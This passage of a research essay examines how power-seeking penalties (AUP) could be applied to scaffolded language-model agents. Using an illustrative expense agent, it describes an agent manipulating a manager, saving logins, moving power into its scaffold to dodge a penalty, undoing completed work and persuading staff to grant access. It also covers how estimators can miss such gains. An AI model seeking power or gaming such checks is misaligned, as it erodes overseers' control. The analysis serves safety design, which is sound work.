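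Test scores are only a rough guide to power, but they illustrate the problem for a penalty. The model's average score nearly doubled when measured in its minimal scaffold, but rose only slightly when measured with whatever scaffold it was using, because most of the ability had been available before. This favours penalising the scaffolded system, since an ability is no more dangerous for being stored in the weights. But there is still reason to keep testing the weights, because habits that once depended on a particular scaffold now carry over into every deployment, including those with access that the original scaffold never had.

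Some of this movement may happen without a separate distillation step. *PATS* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put written skills in a small model's prompt during reinforcement learning. When later tested without the skills in its prompt, the model was more likely to produce the responses they encouraged than a copy trained without them. A network trained this way has absorbed part of its training scaffold, so even testing the "bare" model partly tests that scaffold.

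*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) found that distillation has limits. The scaffold called Qwen3-1.7B many times on each mathematics problem, first to write separate solutions and then to combine them. With 85 calls per problem, it solved 43.6% of the problems. A copy of the same model, trained to reproduce the whole process in a single response, levelled off at about 36%. Fine-tuning more of the weights hardly helped, but switching to a 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap.

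Gai and colleagues prove a related result about finding a route through a graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. A scaffold can query the model about whether one point links to another, keep a list of the points it has visited, and so determine whether a route exists. To answer each query, the model only has to look up one entry in a table. But no network of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve every such routing problem by itself if its written reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length. The proof assumes that the complexity class NL is not contained in TC⁰, which is widely believed but unproven, and it doesn't rule out that a network could solve these problems with longer reasoning.

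This is compatible with Ye and colleagues' success, because their distilled model still worked in a loop and could take many steps, while Gai and colleagues' model had to fit up to 85 calls into one response. Models seem to learn habits fairly easily through distillation, such as checking a file before editing it. A long search may need a larger network or more reasoning, and distillation cannot give a model an administrator login.

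Developers can also train the weights to fit a scaffold that stays in place. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that this raised a small model's performance from 43.1% to 57.4%, while ordinary distillation with the scaffold attached reached only 43.5%. A penalty that measured such a model in a different scaffold could miss much of the improvement. If a regulator or a company's own rules counted only the bare model's power, developers would have a reason to leave abilities in the scaffold, where they would not count.

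## Computing a penalty for the whole system

Counting the power of the whole scaffolded system would remove that reason for leaving abilities outside the weights. But the designer would then have to decide things that are already fixed in a gridworld, such as what the agent consists of and what counts as doing nothing. The five steps here combine published ideas with inferences from the AUP formula. Nobody seems to have published or tested the whole procedure, and the figures for the expense agent are again made up.

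| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draw the boundary | An inventory of accounts, memory, jobs, instances and people | A list of what is inside, and an assumption about how everything outside behaves |
| 2. Define inaction | The boundary and the schedule of automatic jobs | A no-op to compare each action with |
| 3. Estimate | The no-op, a proposed action, and auxiliary goals or a list of capabilities | The change in the system's power |
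| 4. Assign the charge | That change, and estimates for separate parts of the system | The amount to charge the model |
| 5. Apply the charge | The charge and either a weight λ or a limit | A lower reward in training, or a blocked or reviewed action in deployment |

### Step 1: draw the boundary

Moving the boundary between agent and environment changes what the penalty measures. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, observes that researchers may treat the same processing step as part of the agent or the environment, and that the optimal values depend on this choice. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. It repeats Jiang's example of a boundary that runs through the middle of a neural network, so that only the last few layers count as the agent. The paper leaves open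 how to choose between boundaries.

AUP calculates the attainable utility for a goal as if everything inside the system's boundary would work towards that goal from now on, while everything outside would go on behaving as it does. The finance manager agrees to 20% of requests to move money between budgets, so if he is outside the boundary, the system's chance of moving the money is 0.20. If he is inside, he is treated as willing to make any transfer the goal requires, so the chance is 1 before the agent has done anything, and no action can raise it.

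People therefore belong outside the system, even those who usually do what it asks. Placing them there also lets the penalty cover manipulation. If the agent sends the manager a misleading message that makes him agree half the time, the system's chance rises from 0.20 to 0.50, and the penalty is 0.30 before scaling.

A user account belongs inside the system boundary if the agent can operate it without asking anyone for new consent. Shared memory does not act by itself, so it matters little which side of the boundary it is on, but the description of the system's state has to include it. Otherwise an estimator could not detect a saved login.

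Other instances of the model are the hardest to classify as inside or outside the system. An instance that takes orders from the model belongs inside. Leaving out an independent instance opens the loophole that Armstrong's subagent exploited, but including it assumes that it will cooperate, which it might not. A cautious designer could include every instance that the agent started or that runs on the same weights, because copies of one network may respond alike to the same message.

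This step fails when the system changes faster than the inventory. A rule such as "everything the agent can command without fresh consent" stays accurate longer than a list of names, but somebody still has to find out what it covers. A boundary can also be too wide. If it includes all of a company's agents, and one of them can already move the money, a new login for the expense agent adds almost nothing to the penalty. Calculating the penalty for both a narrow and a wide boundary would reveal this. A result of 0.50 for the narrow one and 0 for the wide one would mean that the power already exists elsewhere in the company.

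### Step 2: define inaction

In Turner's gridworlds, the no-op was one of five available actions. For a language model, the nearest equivalent may be an empty string, which *Low impact agency* mentions as a possible no-op. But a scaffold may respond to an empty string by trying again, prompting the model to continue or passing the task to another model, so the designer has to specify what the rest of the system does when the model outputs nothing.

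*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) distinguishes an agent that is present but does nothing from one that was never deployed, because an agent's presence alone can affect its surroundings. A scaffold makes that difference much larger. Suppose a programmer has scheduled a job to connect a budgeting tool tonight, and the connection will raise the system's chance of moving the money from 0.20 to 0.50. The agent can file a claim, use its one chance to request a finance login, or cancel the job. The table gives the unscaled penalty for each action under three definitions of inaction.

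| What "inaction" means | Chance under inaction | File a claim (0.50) | Request the login (0.80) | Cancel the job (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is silent and the job runs | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The model is silent and the job does not run | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| The whole system is off | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

In every row, the penalty for requesting the login is 0.30 higher than the penalty for filing a claim, so the definition doesn't affect that choice. It does affect the last column. In the second and third rows, the model is penalized for a tool it did not choose, and it can reduce its penalty by cancelling a job that people wanted. AUP's usual scaling also fails in the third row, because it divides the penalty by what the system could attain through inaction, which is zero there.

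The first row is the best choice for penalizing the model, but it leaves out any power gained through scheduled jobs. If the model scheduled a job yesterday, it should have been penalized then, and if the estimator missed that gain, this method won't penalize it later. If people scheduled the job, the model shouldn't be penalized, but someone should still know that the system has become more powerful. A separate audit could compare the current system with the last version that people approved, without affecting the model's reward.

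Doing nothing can also be unsafe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where inaction probably leads to a crash. An office agent faces a milder version of this problem whenever it stops halfway through a task. Suppose the expense agent opens an approved administrator session to correct a claim, which raises its chance of moving the money from 0.20 to 0.80. It cannot reopen the session without new approval. Opening the session incurs a penalty of 0.60. Closing it afterwards incurs another 0.60, because doing nothing would have left it open. The total penalty is therefore 1.20 if the agent closes the session and 0.60 if it leaves it open. Penalizing only gains would make the totals equal, but would still give the agent no reason to close the session.

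Comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted would fix this case, since closing the session restores that world. But the same comparison can lead an agent to undo its own work. Lindner and colleagues retell an example in which a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls, then puts the vase back to reduce its penalty. Similarly, an expense agent asked to connect a new payroll system might connect it, collect the reward and disconnect it again. Lindner and colleagues call both helpful and harmful undoing "offsetting" and conclude that existing baselines either allow both or prevent both. One remedy they suggest is to identify the states that result from completing the task and forbid the agent from undoing those states but no others.

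For some tasks, a designer can replace the no-op with a short routine that people know to be safe. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) allows for such a baseline policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related idea of Kosoy's, which uses an agent that always delegates to a human as the reference point. The expense agent's routine could be to close any open session and return the task to the user. Closing the session would then carry no penalty, while leaving it open would add 0.60 at every step. The agent would have a reason to finish quickly, but a ten-step correction would add up to such a large penalty that λ would need to be smaller.

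### Step 3: choose an estimator

Four kinds of estimator could measure the change in power. The table compares what each requires and whether it would count a payroll login that the agent has obtained but not used.

| Estimator | What it requires | Does the unused login register? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate value model | Logged runs in the scaffold, with and without each kind of access | If the runs included similar logins | Collecting the runs |
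| Simulated rollouts | A working copy of the company's systems | If the simulated agent pursues a goal that needs it | Many runs for every action |
| Empowerment from logs | Records of the agent's behaviour | No, unless holding it changes later states | Small, once the logs exist |
| List of capabilities and combinations | Rules for what each combination makes possible | If someone has listed it | Writing and updating the rules |

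A separate value model is the closest match to AUP. It could resemble the estimator that Li and colleagues trained on logged tool calls, but ordinary logs would not be enough, because an agent that has only filed expenses leaves no record of how well it could move money between budgets. The developer would have to assign the auxiliary goals to agents in a test copy of the finance system and record how often they succeeded. If the designer later moved a second instance from outside the boundary to inside, the model would have to be retrained, because its values were estimated for a different system.

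Rollouts need no trained value model. The designer runs the simulated system forward many times after the action and many times after the no-op, then compares the success rates. Language models vary between identical runs, so the accuracy of the comparison depends on the number of runs. When the chance of success is near 0.5, 100 runs of each alternative give a typical error of about 0.07 in the difference. Reducing this to 0.01 takes 5,000 runs of each. Because the penalty uses the absolute value of the difference, noise alone can produce a penalty. With 100 runs of each, an action with no effect would incur an average penalty of about 0.056 for every auxiliary goal.

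What the simulated agent does after the action also matters. In AUP's planning experiments, it did nothing further. Lindner and colleagues object that such an agent can jump but cannot plan its landing, and suggest using the agent's current policy instead. Neither is ideal for measuring power, because an agent that does nothing after obtaining a login gains nothing from it during the rollout, and one that goes back to filing expenses may not either. The simulated system has to try to achieve the auxiliary goal after the action.

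Estimating empowerment from logs doesn't require choosing auxiliary goals. In the WebArena tests, training the estimator added about 5% to the cost of collecting the logs, and *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* reports that the estimates stabilized after about half the data. But the method can miss a login that the agent saves and never uses, because it leaves almost no trace in later states. The method can also wrongly count varied error messages as control. It is better suited to finding important moments in past runs than to setting a penalty before an action.

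The capability list, by contrast, has the advantage of covering access that no agent has used yet. Spera shows that finding everything a system can reach takes a number of steps proportional to n + mk, for n capabilities and m rules with at most k prerequisites each. With 200 capabilities and 1,000 rules of up to three prerequisites, that is about 3,200 steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly. Finding every minimal dangerous combination, meaning one that is no longer dangerous if any member is removed, can be much harder because there may be too many to list. If a forbidden action needs ten things and the system can get each of them in two ways, there are at least 1,024. The paper's own definitions imply that checking whether a given set is one of these combinations is easy, although Spera claims it is hard. A program only has to work out what the set can reach, then repeat this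 with each member removed in turn. Spera suggests compiling all the combinations once in advance, which makes it quick to check a group of agents if there are not too many combinations.

A designer could turn the list into a penalty by weighting each capability by its importance and adding up the weights of those the action makes newly reachable. This penalty would miss the danger of acquiring the first of two capabilities that are dangerous together. Spera also defines a "near-miss frontier" of capabilities that are the only missing prerequisite for some rule, and claims that every safe expansion starts there. The paper's three-capability example contradicts this claim. A system that starts with nothing can safely acquire u₁, but u₁ is not on the frontier because the only rule also needs u₂. A warning based on the frontier would therefore appear only when the system already had one of the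 two capabilities.

No single estimator covers everything, but the four could be combined according to how much work each takes. The list-based estimate could run whenever somebody changes the agent's access, and the value model could score each action. It would then be practical to run rollouts for the few actions on which the list and the value model disagree. None of the four can account for a scheduler that is missing from the logs, the simulator and the list.

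### Step 4: assign the charge

After estimating the whole system's power, the designer has to decide how much of it to attribute to the model. Suppose the model has a power of 0.1 without the scaffold, the scaffold has 0.1 without the model, and together they have 0.8. The separate figures add up to only 0.2, so the remaining 0.6 comes from combining the two.

The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides such a total among the parts. Each part's share is the amount it adds when the parts join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

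| Order of joining | The model adds | The scaffold adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model, then scaffold | 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 |
| Scaffold, then model | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two shares always add up to the total. A different rule penalizes each part for its full marginal contribution, meaning the power the system would lose without it. That gives 0.7 to the model and 0.7 to the scaffold, a total of 1.4 for a system whose power is 0.8. This is a worse account of the system's total power, but training depends on how the penalty changes when the network's weights or actions change.

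In the next table, the developer subtracts the model's penalty from its reward. In the first change, training makes the model worse at using the scaffold's logins, so the joint power of the model and scaffold falls from 0.8 to 0.6. In the second, the model writes a script that can move money without the model, so the scaffold's separate power rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while the joint power stays at 0.8.

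| Rule | Charge at the start | After the first change | After the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley share | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Full marginal contribution | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Whole system's power | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The first change lowers the Shapley penalty by 0.1 and the other two penalties by 0.2, so the Shapley rule puts half as much pressure on reducing joint power as the other two do. The marginal and whole-system rules give equal pressure here because they differ only by the scaffold's power on its own, which retraining the network does not affect.

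A worse problem is that the script lowers the model's penalty under both Shapley and the marginal rule, although the system is as powerful as before and now depends less on the model. Training under either rule would therefore reward a network for building power into its scaffold. Penalizing the network for the whole system's power removes this incentive. The same applies to individual actions, so the model's penalty should use the full change that an action makes to the system's power. The Shapley split would still be useful in a report to the people who maintain the scaffold, because they can act on the scaffold's 0.4 share, while a penalty can't train the scaffold.

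Even if the split is only reported, it depends on figures that are hard to define. A scaffold without a model usually does nothing, so its power alone might be 0 instead of 0.1, which would make the shares 0.45 for the model and 0.35 for the scaffold. Running the scaffold with a weak substitute model would give different shares again.

The number of combinations to test for exact Shapley values also doubles with each added component. In *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), Ming Liu, a data scientist at Amazon, tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components to calculate these values. Ten components would require 1,024 combinations. The tests used a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters and measured task scores rather than power.

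| Component | Share on multi-step reading questions | Share on school arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection on each step | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning instructions | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Under a penalty of this kind, a component with a negative share would receive a credit, even though it might be harmful in other combinations. The shares also vary between tasks and probably between models, so a split calculated for one model would not be safe to reuse for another. On the reading questions, adding reflection to tool use lowered the small model's score by 0.072 and raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score by the same amount.

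*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applied the same idea to planning, reasoning and action modules. On algebra problems, the modules' shares correlated with another language model's ratings of their work, with coefficients of 0.67 to 0.81. This is some evidence that Shapley values can identify useful parts of an agent, but the shares again measure contributions to success at assigned tasks.

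### Step 5: apply the charge, and repeat the estimate

Applying the penalty during training affects every copy of the weights and adds no computation at run time. Software can also calculate the penalty before an action during deployment and, if it is too high, block the action or ask a person. This check can use the actual list of tools and permissions, but it does not change the weights.

Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range of λ in training can be small, and that a designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in fixed steps may jump from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe. They also describe λ as a way to enforce a limit. A designer could, for example, limit the system's power gain to 0.05 per task, then adjust λ in training until the agent stays within that limit. Managers would find such a limit easier to discuss than a value of λ, although it relies on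 the same uncertain estimates.

For a deployment check, Lindner and colleagues suggest a gentler use of the penalty, asking the designer for feedback when it is high. This suits noisy estimates because a false alarm takes up a person's time instead of stopping the work. The amount of computation still has to be manageable. If an agent takes 40 actions to process a batch of receipts, and each check uses 5,000 rollouts of the action and 5,000 of the no-op, the batch needs 400,000 simulated runs. Checking every action is realistic only with the value model or the capability list.

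Either use requires new estimates when tools or permissions change. Suppose saving a particular key was harmless last week, so the check stored a penalty of 0 for it. If the IT department has since given another instance the matching key, the same action now gives the system both keys. Stored results should expire whenever someone replaces the model, connects a tool, adds an instance or widens an account's access. With the capability list, part of this re-estimation takes little compute. When someone adds a rule, Spera's method first checks for the rule's prerequisites, and if any is missing, the system's reach is unchanged.

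The penalty also needs a fixed reference point, because small changes can each pass the limit but add up to a large one. For example, twenty changes that each add 0.02 would pass a limit of 0.05 per change but raise the system's power by 0.40 in total. Comparing the system every month with the version that people last approved would catch this. After training, this comparison can lead to a tighter check or another round of training, but it does not change the weights by itself.

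### Limiting access directly

Much of this work may be avoidable. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research propose that policymakers limit three things outside the model: its *deployment context* (what people use it for and where), its affordances, and its *permissions* (the actions it is authorized to take with those affordances). For example, an agent's affordances might include a connection to a social media site, with permission to read posts but not to publish them.

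They chose this approach because researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, and at what level. For each affordance, they advise asking whether the task requires it and considering every action it could enable. Permissions should then follow the security principle of *least privilege*, which allows only what the task needs. They recommend reassessing these limits at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. They would also rule out some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits.

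Unlike a penalty, a limit needs no value estimates, auxiliary goals or λ, and it holds even if the network has learned nothing about avoiding power. But the designer has to list every action a tool could enable. That list is short for a tool that submits claims, but a command line enables endlessly many actions.

The AUP formula shows when limits are enough. If none of the agent's available actions can change what the system could attain, a correct penalty is zero for every action, so calculating it adds nothing. An expense agent comes close to this condition if it can only read receipts and submit claims, and cannot start instances, edit its settings, or obtain other logins. Software outside the agent's control has to enforce those limits. Someone also has to check that the permitted tools are harmless in combination with each other and with other agents' tools. The people who receive the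 agent's messages must not be able to grant it more access on request. Under those conditions, limits achieve what a penalty would, with less effort and more reliably.

Permission limits are no longer enough when the work itself requires the power. An agent that manages accounts for an IT department needs permission to create them, and the same permission lets it create a spare account for itself. A rule might separate the two cases if the company keeps a reliable list of new employees, but many tasks have no such list. A penalty could in principle apply only to the spare account, provided the estimator can predict who will control it.

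Stix and colleagues expect their own approach to weaken over time. Tight limits make an agent less useful, so companies will have growing incentives to relax them, and more capable systems may find ways around the limits or persuade people to grant more access. A penalty addresses persuasion earlier, because asking for access is itself an action. A network trained under a penalty might never send the request, whereas a limit works only if the person at the IT desk refuses it.
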